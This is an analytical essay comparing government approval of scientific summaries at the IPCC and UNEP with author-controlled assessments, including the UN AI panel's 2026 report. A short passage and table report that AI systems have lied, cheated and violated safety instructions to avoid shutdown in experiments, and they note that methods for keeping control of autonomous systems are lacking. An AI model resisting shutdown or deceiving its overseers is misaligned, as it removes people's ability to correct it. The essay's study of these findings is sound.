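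Hughes interprets approval as a struggle over what climate change means, and therefore over who must do something about it. Delegates know that a category or phrase in the summary can turn up later in the treaty talks, so they start negotiating during approval and spend hours on wording that looks trivial to an author. This also explains how one country's objections can change over time. Saudi Arabia long concentrated on the certainty of the science. By 2022 it was asking for the word "unabated" in sentences about cutting emissions, and Hughes found seven such requests recorded in a single session.

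Hughes also considers reputation. David Warrilow, who represented Britain for two decades, knew both the science and the procedure, and chairs turned to him to broker deals. Delegates with such standing can win changes that a newcomer could not. They can also lose it if their country obstructs too often, which creates lasting resentment. This standing isn't written into the rules, and delegates to a new body would take years to develop it.

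In her chapter *Governmental Approval*, in De Pryck and Hulme, Kari De Pryck emphasises that governments come to share ownership of a report gradually, from approving its outline through to the final session. She distinguishes two ideas of consensus that coexist in that session. One narrows the text to what everyone finds most robust, while the other widens it until it includes every party's concerns. The second helps explain why summaries grow. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons for the IPCC's standing with policymakers, but she also thinks governments can make the text less useful by steering it away from identifiable countries and industries.

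The record from Interlaken gives some evidence that approval creates commitment, at least inside the IPCC. Delegates and the chair repeatedly defended a phrase by saying that governments had already approved it in an earlier summary. Saudi Arabia demanded the agreed wording on removing carbon dioxide from the air, and Germany called it "really worrying" that delegates were setting aside sentences they had approved before. But delegates mostly invoked approved language when it suited them. Past approval gave them a strong argument but did not stop anyone from reopening the text.

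### Authors who gained and authors who gave in

Few researchers would now agree with John Houghton, who co-chaired the working group that met in Madrid and wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. But O'Reilly and colleagues found general agreement among authors that approval can make a summary more readable and relevant. Delegates often have more time to prepare than the authors, who have other jobs, and they read the whole document, while each author is responsible for a few paragraphs. One author reported that the approved text was closer to their original wording, and "more nuanced but less punchy" than the version that went into the session. Delegates there had undone some of the simplification from earlier editing.

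Others regretted what they had accepted. One author thought that governments had pressed the team into moderating conclusions that the evidence supported, and added, "maybe I gave in too much". Another said that "at 4 am you just say yes". The 2022 session on mitigation seems to have been the worst. An interviewee recalled authors in tears as governments added qualifiers and figures were removed. The authors had tried beforehand to guess what each country would tolerate, and one concluded that this had been pointless. If that is right, softening a draft in advance can make it less candid without making the meeting easier.

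These authors also had more power than the rules suggest. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the fifth assessment's synthesis report, describes how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates, who needed them, became more cooperative and reached agreement the next day. The threat works because a summary without its scientists would be worth little to governments. But authors can't use it for every sentence, and it did not save the figures in Berlin.

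### Fights are easier to remember than clarifications

Accounts like these show how approval can change a text, but they are a poor guide to how often it does, because people write down what surprised or angered them. Hughes observes that most government interventions lead to a substituted word or a reordered sentence. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's notes on Interlaken cover more than a dozen sub-paragraphs in a line or two each and record no disagreement over them in plenary.

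Press coverage is even more selective. EcoWatch, which relied mainly on those notes, reported that major emitters and fossil fuel producers had weakened the summary. It quoted a journalist's claim that Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change and that Saudi Arabia's opposition kept the line out. In the notes, Finland appears to have made this remark while supporting Denmark's sentence about electricity prices, and Saudi Arabia opposed Denmark's sentence.

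EcoWatch also reported that China had opposed a footnote on how far emissions must fall by 2035. China did ask to delete it, but then proposed putting all the numbers in a table directly below the paragraph, where readers are more likely to see them. EcoWatch's list also omits the new sentence on unpaid climate finance, which clearly made the summary more candid.

Even the better sources, the published notes, mainly cover the plenary. When they mention contact groups, where the hardest bargaining takes place, they do not attribute positions to countries. Researchers must reconstruct that bargaining from interviews, in which authors tend to remember their own paragraphs and delegates have reasons to be discreet. Even dramatic events are uncertain. Newspapers reported that a lead author walked out of a 2007 session after Chinese and Saudi objections lowered the certainty of a statement, but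 accounts of the incident differ.

Outsiders have almost no comparable accounts of the AI bodies. Bengio's description of the UN AI panel and the short account of procedure in the AI Safety Report both come from people who ran the process. An independent observer could use the IPCC sessions as a guide to what to look for. Tactics that depend on a national veto and an approaching deadline should be rare under author control, but differences in preparation, deference to respected members and reluctance to appear alone in a dissent note could all affect an AI summary.

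## When approval fails, or was never required: comparisons between bodies

Climate, environmental and ozone assessments include at least one summary that governments approved, one that they tried and failed to approve, and one that they were not asked to approve. Researchers can compare these cases to test whether approval makes governments more likely to stand by a report and use it.

### Approved in October, disputed in December

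Governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C of warming when they concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015, and approved its summary in October 2018. According to an account carried by the Bangladeshi news agency BSS, the report found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by nearly half within 12 years to limit warming to that level.

Nine weeks later, delegates discussed the report at the UN climate talks in Katowice, Poland. The draft text before the committee on scientific advice "noted" the report. The Maldives, speaking for an alliance of small island states, asked the committee to "welcome" it instead, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018). The European Union, the least developed countries, Norway, Canada and others supported this, but Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Russia and the United States did not. REDD-Monitor's blog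 post *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) pointed out that these four included the world's three largest oil producers.

The argument lasted two and a half hours, according to Climate Home News' *Climate science on 1.5C erased at UN talks*. In a huddle, delegates considered "welcome the effort of the IPCC experts", which would have thanked the authors without accepting their findings, but many countries rejected it. The committee worked by consensus, so four governments could block a word that almost all the others wanted. Climate Action Network's *IPCC SR1.5* (2018), a campaign newsletter, reported that the matter then passed to the conference's presidency. A week later, the conference's closing decision welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use the information in it, but did not say that governments accepted its conclusions.

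None of the four had blocked the summary in October, although Saudi Arabia and the United States had recorded reservations. In Katowice the American delegate repeated that approving the summary did not imply endorsing its findings. *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report* quotes a State Department statement that the United States would not welcome the report because this "would denote endorsement". The United States therefore treated the word "welcome" in a treaty text as a bigger commitment than its agreement to every line of the summary.

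The American disclaimers are strong evidence against the common belief that approval binds every government to the findings. But a government needs to deny a commitment only if others would otherwise assume it. The disclaimers therefore also suggest that other diplomats thought approval carried some commitment, and that the United States could escape it fairly easily by publicly denying it.

The positions countries took in Katowice closely matched their interests, so approval of the summary explains little about them. The countries that wanted to welcome the report had approved its summary too, but they would probably have defended it whoever had settled the wording. Small island states face some of the worst effects of warming, and they and many others stressed that governments had commissioned the report themselves.

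### The American retreat

The United States joined the 2018 consensus under an administration that had already cut its contributions to the IPCC. In Donald Trump's second presidency, it stopped taking part. Carbon Brief reports that the United States missed the IPCC's session in Hangzhou in March 2025, the first it had missed since 1988, and then another in Lima in October. NASA ended its contract to support the working group on mitigation. The government nominated no authors for the seventh assessment and paid nothing in 2025.

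In January 2026 Trump formalized this policy by signing a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part. A government leaves when it stops attending, nominating authors and paying, and it could presumably return by starting again.

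The withdrawal is weak evidence about line-by-line approval. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* counts 66 bodies on the list, including UN Energy and UN Oceans. Those two do not ask governments to approve scientific summaries, so the IPCC's drafting rules can hardly have been the reason for leaving.

The US withdrawal shows how a government can weaken an assessment without disputing its text. Carbon Brief calculates that the United States had supplied about $67 million over the IPCC's history, around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the European Union.

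While the American government stays away, it has no say in the wording of the seventh assessment, although 55 of the authors work at American institutions. If a later administration returns to climate diplomacy, its use of the seventh assessment could show whether American support depends on having approved the text. If it relied on the seventh as readily as on the sixth, that would suggest approval mattered little. Defenders of approval would expect it to refuse to rely on conclusions that the United States never agreed to.

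The memorandum also covers IPBES, the biodiversity body, which is the other main example of line-by-line approval. IPBES divides the work between governments and experts much as the IPCC does. Oweke, at the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the IPBES assessment cycle at three years, compared with six or seven years for the IPCC. Approval therefore does not require a cycle as long as the IPCC's, though even three years would be too slow for AI.

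### A fight over dates

The governments that remain in the IPCC have spent more than two years arguing about when to publish the seventh assessment. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, Antigua and Barbuda's delegation complained that the timetable is normally procedural and "not negotiated by governments". The main question is whether all three volumes will be ready for the UN's stocktake of climate action, which ends at a summit in late 2028.

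By the end of the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa, delegates had reduced seven proposals to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, lists them.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
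| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan also reports that the technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts and officials examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science volume would be out by then. Options 1 and 4 would still get the other two volumes to ministers before the summit, so the dispute is mostly over which volumes ministers will have for the final political negotiations.

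Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the volumes on impacts and mitigation in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*. They argued that a compressed timetable would overburden reviewers and governments, and that the IPCC should protect its scientific independence. Their case is reasonable, since the IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025 and the fastest options leave those authors about three years. But the least developed countries, which usually find it hardest to review long drafts, were disappointed that the meeting set no date. Zambia thought the IPCC could meet the 2028 deadline and still include developing countries if it avoided overlapping reviews and gave those countries more support.

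The positions had barely moved by the November climate summit in Antalya, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo* (2026). China backed Kenya's request for more time and resources, while the European Union and small island states wanted no delay.

Governments spent six meetings disputing the date of an IPCC report. This is some evidence that the IPCC's reports matter in negotiations, but it does not show why. Governments may value the reports because they approve the summaries, because they trust the scientists, or because the stocktake needs a common source of evidence.

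The dispute also shows that when an assessment runs by consensus, a government that expects an unwelcome finding can try to delay the whole volume as well as bargain over the sentence. When governments agreed a budget for 2027 in December, the IPCC announced that it could continue its work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called that announcement "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions". The UN AI panel is less exposed to such delay, since the General Assembly has already set an annual schedule for its report and the panel's members write it without a plenary.

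### Nairobi, 2025: a report without its summary

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes a broad assessment called the Global Environment Outlook every five or six years. For the seventh edition, 287 experts from 82 countries wrote more than 1,200 pages. Governments could comment on the summary for policymakers well before the approval meeting. UNEP's timeline, in *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future*, lists two government reviews, from November 2024 to January 2025 and from August to October 2025.

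Despite these reviews, delegates spent five days in Nairobi at the end of October trying to approve the summary line by line and failed. AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025), which draws on minutes of the meeting, reports that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. The news story *U.S. Helped to Weaken Report at U.N. Environment Talks, Participants Say* adds that Russia and Iran joined Saudi Arabia and the United States in objecting to language on fossil fuels, biodiversity and plastics.

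People involved explained the failure differently. Robert Watson, a co-chair of the report and a former head of both the IPCC and IPBES, said that a small number of countries had "hijacked the process". *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* (The Energy Mix, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States stayed away until the very end, then joined by teleconference to reject most of the report. Inger Andersen, UNEP's executive director, also told AFP that the Americans had spoken only at the end. But she said that several countries had significant disagreements, and she defended their right to dissent. The European Union, Britain and several other countries criticised "diversion attempts" without naming anyone.

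Watson and Andersen agree about when the United States intervened, so they differ mainly over whether the objections were legitimate. The range of disputed subjects suggests that the summary might have failed even without the American statement. It also mattered that the authors were unwilling to water down or change their findings, as the BBC's *UN environment report 'hijacked' over fossil fuels* reports.

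According to the SDG Knowledge Hub, a news service on sustainable development, UNEP published the full report anyway in December, with an executive summary and a set of key messages. Readers still got a short version, but without governments' approval. At the launch, Watson told reporters that the world clearly had to eliminate the use of fossil fuels over the coming decades, so the public heard the finding that the objectors had stopped governments from endorsing.

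Fossil fuel producers objected to similar language in the IPCC's sixth assessment. According to Hai, references to the need for a phase-out disappeared and governments approved the summaries. In Nairobi, the scientists kept the finding, but governments did not approve the summary. It was probably easier for the scientists to refuse a compromise because the institution could publish its own summary if talks failed. Designers of an AI assessment that required approval would have to decide in advance whether its authors could do the same.

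The outcome in Nairobi was worse for the authors only if approval would have led governments to use the report more. Delegates at the UN Environment Assembly that December could not agree on how to mention the report in their decision on UNEP's strategy, so the decision does not mention it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). The European Union and Mexico regretted that governments had not adopted the summary. The Assembly's ministerial declaration nevertheless welcomed the report's launch.

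The sixth edition had a warmer reception. Governments approved its summary in January 2019, and two months later the Assembly adopted a resolution whose title included the words "endorsement of the Global Environment Outlook". Trump was president on both occasions, so a change of president cannot explain the difference, though his second administration has rejected environmental cooperation much more broadly than his first. The seventh edition may have received less recognition because governments had not approved its summary. It is just as likely that the disagreements that blocked approval of the summary in October also caused the trouble in December.

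The wording governments use to welcome a report is also a poor guide to what approval achieves. In 2018 they welcomed the "timely completion" of an IPCC report whose summary they had approved. In 2025 they welcomed the launch of a report whose summary they had failed to approve. Both times, they acknowledged that the report existed without saying it was right.

### Ozone: a summary that scientists settle

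Governments act on some assessments without approving a summary. The best example is the scientific assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty controlling chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has helped lead their preparation.

NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1998) reports that scientists finished that year's edition at a meeting in Les Diablerets, Switzerland, where the 73 participants discussed the draft, decided on the final changes to the chapters and prepared the executive summary themselves. Of the 304 scientists who worked on the assessment, 218 helped to prepare it and 148 reviewed it, so 62 must have done both. The field is small and has few experts to spare, so outside criticism is harder to find than in the IPCC.

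Governments do have some influence. For the 2014 edition, the co-chairs considered experts suggested by countries, according to NOAA (2014). A steering committee of the co-chairs and four other scientists oversaw the work. The edition's summary was titled the *Assessment for Decision-Makers*, so it was meant for the same readers as an IPCC summary. IGSD's *Science report confirms Montreal Protocol’s past successes, warns of future danger* (2014) reproduces a UN notice that describes it as the work of a panel of 300 scientists.

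The treaty gives governments a reason to read these reports. Under Article 6, as quoted in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2002), the countries in the treaty must assess its controls using available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and must convene panels of experts who report to them. The scientists write what they think the evidence supports. Governments then bargain hard over which chemicals to restrict and how fast, but not over how the reports describe the science.

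NOAA's *International Ozone-Layer Assessments* credits the reports with guiding policymakers as they strengthened the treaty. NOAA helped write the reports, so it is not a neutral judge, but the timing is consistent with its claim. Author control did not stop governments from acting. In 1987 they agreed only to halve the use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 they decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996, while assessments were appearing every few years.

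Acting on ozone depletion was also much easier than acting on climate change. The ozone scientists address a narrow question, mainly how one group of manufactured chemicals affects one part of the atmosphere. Other panels cover the health and environmental effects and the technical and economic options. The IPCC's mitigation volume covers energy, transport, farming and the responsibilities of different countries. The last of these caused the deadlock in Berlin. The IPCC's volume on physical science is a fairer comparison, though Saudi Arabia fought over that as well.

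Chemical companies also developed substitutes for CFCs, so a government could accept that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and still expect its citizens to have refrigerators. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the switch. An oil exporter that accepts an equally clear finding about fossil fuels has no comparable substitute for the income it would lose, so it has far more reason to resist the wording.

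The treaty was also already working. Its members met regularly, could tighten the controls, and had agreed in advance to use scientific advice. They might have approved the ozone summaries without much trouble if asked, so their use of the reports does not show how author control performs when powerful governments strongly dislike a finding.

AI assessments finalize their text the same way the ozone panel does, but they have few of its advantages. They cover a wide range of risks and benefits, and no treaty obliges governments to consult them before deciding on controls. Some AI risks may have cheap technical remedies, which would make findings about them easier to accept. For others, such as losing control of a highly capable system, experts have not yet agreed on a remedy.

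### Why the bodies are hard to compare

Katowice shows that approval is not enough to secure a government's support, and the ozone assessments show that governments can act on a summary they did not approve. These cases correct strong claims about approval. But anyone designing a new body needs to know how much support approval adds on average, and the cases are too few and differ too much in subject, treaty, cost and membership to show that.

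Even a large collection of cases could mislead readers about the effect of approval, because governments fail to approve a summary when they already disagree about its contents. Suppose there are ten uncontroversial reports and ten contentious ones. Governments approve nine of the first group and five of the second. They use 80% of the uncontroversial reports and 40% of the contentious ones, whether or not they approved them. On average, they use about 66% of the approved reports and 47% of the unapproved ones. Approval would seem to increase use by 19 percentage points, although it has no effect in this example. The contrast between the sixth and seventh editions of the Global Environment Outlook may partly reflect the same problem.

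Comparing bodies could also make approval look less effective than it is. Governments might demand approval mainly on subjects where they expect disagreement, such as climate change, and leave the text to scientists where they expect to agree, as with ozone. Approved reports would then meet more resistance than unapproved ones, even if approval reduced resistance.

Comparisons within one body would avoid some of these problems. They could, for example, match approved findings with equally inconvenient ones that appear only in the chapters. Closely matched pairs may be rare, though, because governments try hardest to remove the findings that trouble them most.

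There are no approved AI summaries to study, but researchers could run an experiment with officials. They would show all the officials the same finding about AI, but tell half of them that governments had agreed to it line by line and the other half that independent experts had written it. They would then ask whether the officials would cite it in advice to a minister. Comparing the two groups' answers would isolate the effect of the label, but would not show whether governments would act on the finding.

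## What author control has produced in AI, 2024 to 2026

Governments have never approved the summary of an AI assessment line by line, so nobody can compare an approved AI summary with an unapproved one. But the published reports show how experts handle disagreement when no government can overrule them, and how governments respond to a text they could not change.

### Disagreement and backing in the AI Safety Report

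The first full AI Safety Report, in January 2025, handled loss of control, one of its most contested subjects, by describing the disagreement among experts. It defined loss of control as a future situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. According to the summary, experts broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause this, but they disagreed about the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

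An adviser who thinks the danger is exaggerated can find that view in the main text of such a report, so has less reason to ask for a dissent note. Readers learn that the experts are divided, which a single compromise sentence would hide, but not how many hold each view. A government can also quote whichever view suits it.

The passage is also some evidence of restraint by Bengio, who as Chair had the final say over the wording. In the United Nations transcript of a July 2026 press conference, he warns that AI systems might soon speed up AI research and adds that "we're not ready". He could have given his own view more weight in 2025. However, one passage cannot show how he used his authority elsewhere in the report.

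The United States attended the Bletchley summit, which entitled it to an adviser on the first report, but it is not among the countries that nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments do not approve the report, so they can back it only in weaker ways, such as nominating an adviser or praising it in public. Bengio's team still published the report without an American nominee, and large American AI companies reviewed the draft. In Nairobi a few months earlier, by contrast, American objections had helped to prevent governments from approving UNEP's summary.

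The absence may still affect how widely the report is used. The UN AI panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. American attention therefore matters more to a report on the most capable AI systems than attention from any other country.

### A report written in six weeks

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) worked much faster than Bengio's team, which spent February to July 2025 just planning the 2026 edition. The panel first met in March 2026, then held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters at the launch on 1 July that the panel had written the text in about a month and a half.

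The report shows signs of haste. Its reference list includes the 2026 AI Safety Report twice, under different numbers, and a sentence on the weakness of evaluation methods refers readers to a section on market concentration. These errors do not change any finding, but outside reviewers would probably have caught them. The panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later reports.

None of the panel's 40 members used the right to have a disagreement stated at the end of the report. This is limited evidence that they agreed, because a member who rejected one sentence could rely on the panel's disclaimer and avoid the awkwardness of a separate statement. The disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". It calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

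### "The floor of our concern"

On 19 June, Ressa told the General Assembly, in the briefing recorded by UN Transcripts, that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Governments would therefore receive "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", she said. She repeated the phrase at the launch, where she called the report the minimum that all the members agreed on.

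Ressa's account is direct testimony from a co-chair that authors can make a report less candid without any government editing it. She described roughly what Brysse and colleagues had suspected, that scientists become more cautious in groups. But she did not identify a finding that the members had weakened, and an outsider would need the earlier drafts to tell whether the members dropped well-supported claims or only weak ones.

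Ressa's two descriptions also imply different rules for accepting text. Suppose five members rate the seriousness of a risk at 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and each will accept any sentence no stronger than their own rating. If all five must accept the sentence, it can go no higher than 2, the floor. Under the majority rule Bengio described, three are enough, so it can go as high as 6, the centre, and the members at 2 and 4 will think it exaggerated. A government that reads the report as a floor could then be wrong to assume that every member is at least as worried as the text.

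Ressa told the Assembly that members from different countries had found it "remarkably easy" to agree on most issues. The disagreements were less between countries than over how much attention to give to risks and to opportunities, and she credited members from developing countries with pressing for opportunities.

At least one sentence in the executive summary would probably have caused a long dispute in a plenary. The panel writes that concentrating AI capabilities in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability". In the same summary, it says companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. By comparison, governments in Berlin removed figures that only sorted countries by income. Two Chinese and two American experts sit on the UN AI panel, and none registered an objection. No government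 has tried to remove the sentence, but author control let the panel publish it without negotiating with the countries it concerns.

### Four findings in the summary and the full text

The table compares the panel's executive summary with its full text on four contested subjects, as a rough check on whether the summary lost anything.

| Subject | Executive summary | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping control of highly autonomous systems | Reliable methods "are lacking" | Reliable methods "remain underdeveloped" |
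| AI systems resisting shutdown | They have violated safety instructions to avoid it "in laboratory settings" | They have lied and cheated to avoid it; the passage does not mention laboratories |
| Misuse of biology | AI may help novices cause harm in several fields, including biotechnology | AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological attacks, but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" |
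| Jobs | Without complementary investment, AI risks displacing workers | Young American workers in exposed jobs have lost ground, Danish data show almost no effect, and research allows no clear conclusion |

The summary is stronger than the full text on control but more careful on shutdown, where it makes clear that the behaviour occurred in experiments. On biology and jobs, it leaves out uncertainty that the full text includes. Four findings are too few to reveal a pattern. Both texts also passed the same sign-off, so comparing them cannot show what the members removed from both.

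The sentence on control shows a benefit and a drawback of not having a plenary. A delegate who wanted a weaker summary could have asked for "underdeveloped", and the authors could hardly have objected to their own wording. The delegate could also have asked what evidence supported the finding. In the full text, the panel cites only *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues on designing AI systems that accept correction. The paper is much older than the AI agents the panel discusses. The finding may well be right, but a claim about what is possible in 2026 needs more recent support, and a sceptical government would have had reason to demand it.

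The launch only partly kept the balance that the members had negotiated. The executive summary opens by defining "balanced" as free of undue optimism or pessimism, and describes benefits before risks. Ressa also acknowledged the benefits, but the three headlines she then gave reporters were all warnings: progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and "control is not guaranteed". On its page for the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise gives one "central warning", that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

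### Findings that come close to advice

Both co-chairs say that the panel does not make recommendations. At the launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release. The American government had just let two Anthropic models back onto the market after withdrawing them. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role. Ressa argued that keeping to the evidence makes the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila".

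An AFP reporter then pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate science without getting governments to do enough. Bengio answered that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, citing the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to separate the science from the policy discussion. The Global Dialogue would deal with policy, and scientists could still argue for policies elsewhere in their own names.

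The panel does not always keep to this separation in the report. It calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists, and suggests that a global AI fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help countries pool resources. It also assumes that the UN is the foremost global forum on cross-border risks of this scale. These passages favour the institution that hosts the panel. Ressa went further at the launch, calling the report "very firm" that governments should regulate the systems that spread manipulative content, not just individual posts.

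A government opposed to a UN role in AI could reasonably have objected in a plenary that such statements go beyond a mandate to be "non-prescriptive". Author control protected these statements as well as the awkward sentence about authoritarian capture.

### A critique from Umeå

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not yet demonstrated its independence. All five are researchers at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. Dignum had also served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

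Tucker and colleagues say the panel was not candid enough because it smoothed over disagreement. Its mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement among scientists, and 40 experts from different disciplines are bound to disagree. Tucker and colleagues think the panel should have made those disputes visible and described the evidence on each side. By contrast, a commentator at Fudan University in Shanghai finds the report's "true value" in the "high degree of scientific consensus" that such different experts reached so quickly.

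The criticism fits the summary better than the full text. The full text presents the American and Danish findings on jobs side by side, and its section on evidence gaps lists seven areas where the panel cannot draw confident conclusions. It also explains that economic forecasts differ because they rest on different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI. But these are disagreements between studies or questions that researchers have not answered. The full text does not identify any question that divided the panel's own members, although Ressa's account of the drafting implies there were many.

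Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel has published no method for settling disputes and no threshold for what counts as consensus. Governments had raised this before the report came out. On 19 June the European Union asked how the panel decides "genuine scientific disagreements" and how the report would reflect them. Bengio described the majority rule and the final sign-off. Ressa added that any member could "register that they can't support a formulation, and that dissent stays visible". She probably meant visible to the other members, because no such dissent appears in the published text.

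Britain asked at the same meeting whether the panel would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered. The next steps listed at the end of the report are to produce thematic briefs and take account of the Global Dialogue. They do not include publishing a procedure for disagreements.

### How exposed the panel is to governments

Tucker and colleagues consider it unclear whether governments filter the panel's reports as they do the IPCC's summaries, but governments had no formal way to edit the text. In its disclaimer the panel claims "full discretion" over the content, and its founding resolution gives governments no chance to review a draft. At the briefing on 19 June, 12 days before publication, delegates heard an outline of the report but did not see its text. South Korea's delegate remarked that the co-chairs had shared "the skeletons". Governments might still have pressed individual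 members in private.

Governments have more influence over the choice of topics. The panel writes that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". But a match between what governments request and what the panel does does not always mean that the panel followed the request. At the June briefing, the European Union suggested thematic briefs on several subjects, including the environment and children, and the panel's report proposes briefs on both. Later in that meeting, however, Ressa read out nearly the same list as the report's and said the panel's members had already discussed those subjects, so they had probably chosen them before the European Union spoke.

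The panel also depends on UN staff. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The drafting staff answered to the panel on content, but they also had to share their work within the panel's secretariat, which the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates. Tucker and colleagues point out that this office has its own policy mandate, and they want a clear barrier between it and the scientific work. Their request is reasonable, given the report's favourable passages about UN platforms and funds. The panel's members may sincerely believe what they wrote, but an outsider cannot tell whether the supporting staff influenced it.

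The panel says its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. Tucker and colleagues object that it has not published the amounts or conditions of their funding, or its members' interests. They stress that these omissions are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Ressa had told the Assembly that members disclose conflicts of interest on a continuing basis, so the panel collects this information but keeps it private. The IPCC also keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable public database.

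The critics are less persuasive when they argue that the panel foregrounds catastrophic risk and the most advanced models, in line with the research interests of some prominent members, and gives much less space to the harms of existing systems. The summary's section on risks covers child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and harm to mental health before any mention of catastrophe, and the full text has separate sections on unequal access, human rights and children. Bengio said that the members chose the seven themes together, as the most pressing for policy. But the panel did not explain how it ranked subjects within those themes, so Tucker and colleagues are right that readers cannot tell whether the ranking reflects considered judgement or who happened to be in the group.

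They also object that the panel warns about developers testing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This is partly fair. The panel cites company documents for several claims, but it apparently took its figure on how fast AI agents are improving from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems but does not build them. Line-by-line approval would not necessarily have improved the mix of sources. Many governments could not have checked the figures, since the panel reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

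### What governments did with the panel

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over the objection of the United States. The vote gave the panel a broad mandate, although 74 of the Assembly's 193 countries abstained or did not vote.

The panel had not yet met, so the American government was objecting to the body itself, not to any finding. Six months earlier, the United States had not stopped the Assembly from creating the panel. India's delegate recalled in June that governments had adopted the terms of reference by consensus, but joining that consensus did not commit the United States to supporting the appointments. The United States opposed one body where experts control the text and left another where it could contest every line, so control over the wording is unlikely to explain its attitude to either.

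About 35 delegations and groups of countries spoke at the June briefing, but the United States did not. None asked to approve or edit the report. France told the panel that its legitimacy would depend on its independence, and urged it not to be afraid to sound the alarm. China supported the panel's independence and objectivity, and Russia wanted a politically neutral text. Saudi Arabia, whose delegates have contested sentences in IPCC summaries for three decades, welcomed the panel on behalf of the Arab Group. It wanted governments to keep a crucial role in any future arrangements for governing AI, but it did not ask for a role in writing the panel's findings.

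This is good evidence that many governments accepted the procedure in advance, but it would be stronger evidence of legitimacy if they had already read something they disliked. Saudi Arabia may also have less to lose from a finding about AI than from one about oil. India came closest to stating a condition when it called for strict adherence to the mandate and said that preserving the negotiated balance was essential to broad ownership of the panel's work. India could only argue for this condition, whereas a government in the IPCC can enforce one by withholding consensus.

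Governments also disagreed about what the panel is for. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China also hoped for practical recommendations. But India, a member of the same group, warned the panel against "policy prescription", and Bengio sided with India. A government that wanted practical advice could therefore consider the report fair and sound but still find little in it to use.

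The UN's leadership has tried to give the report political weight without asking governments to approve it. In the official text of his remarks, published as *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (United Nations, 2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "the first global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind. He then told governments "do not wait" and said "we can no longer say we did not know". This is a weaker claim than the one people make for IPCC summaries, because a government that approves a sentence has at least declined to object to it, whereas any government that received the panel's report can be said to know about it. Guterres left before the questions began, out of respect for the panel's independence.

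Delegates had five days to read the report before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. South Korea had asked in June to see it early so that delegations could prepare. More than 30 of the panel's 40 members were due to attend, according to a United Nations media notice, so delegates could question the people who wrote the report. The meeting could show whether governments were interested in the report, but it was too early to show whether they would rely on it.

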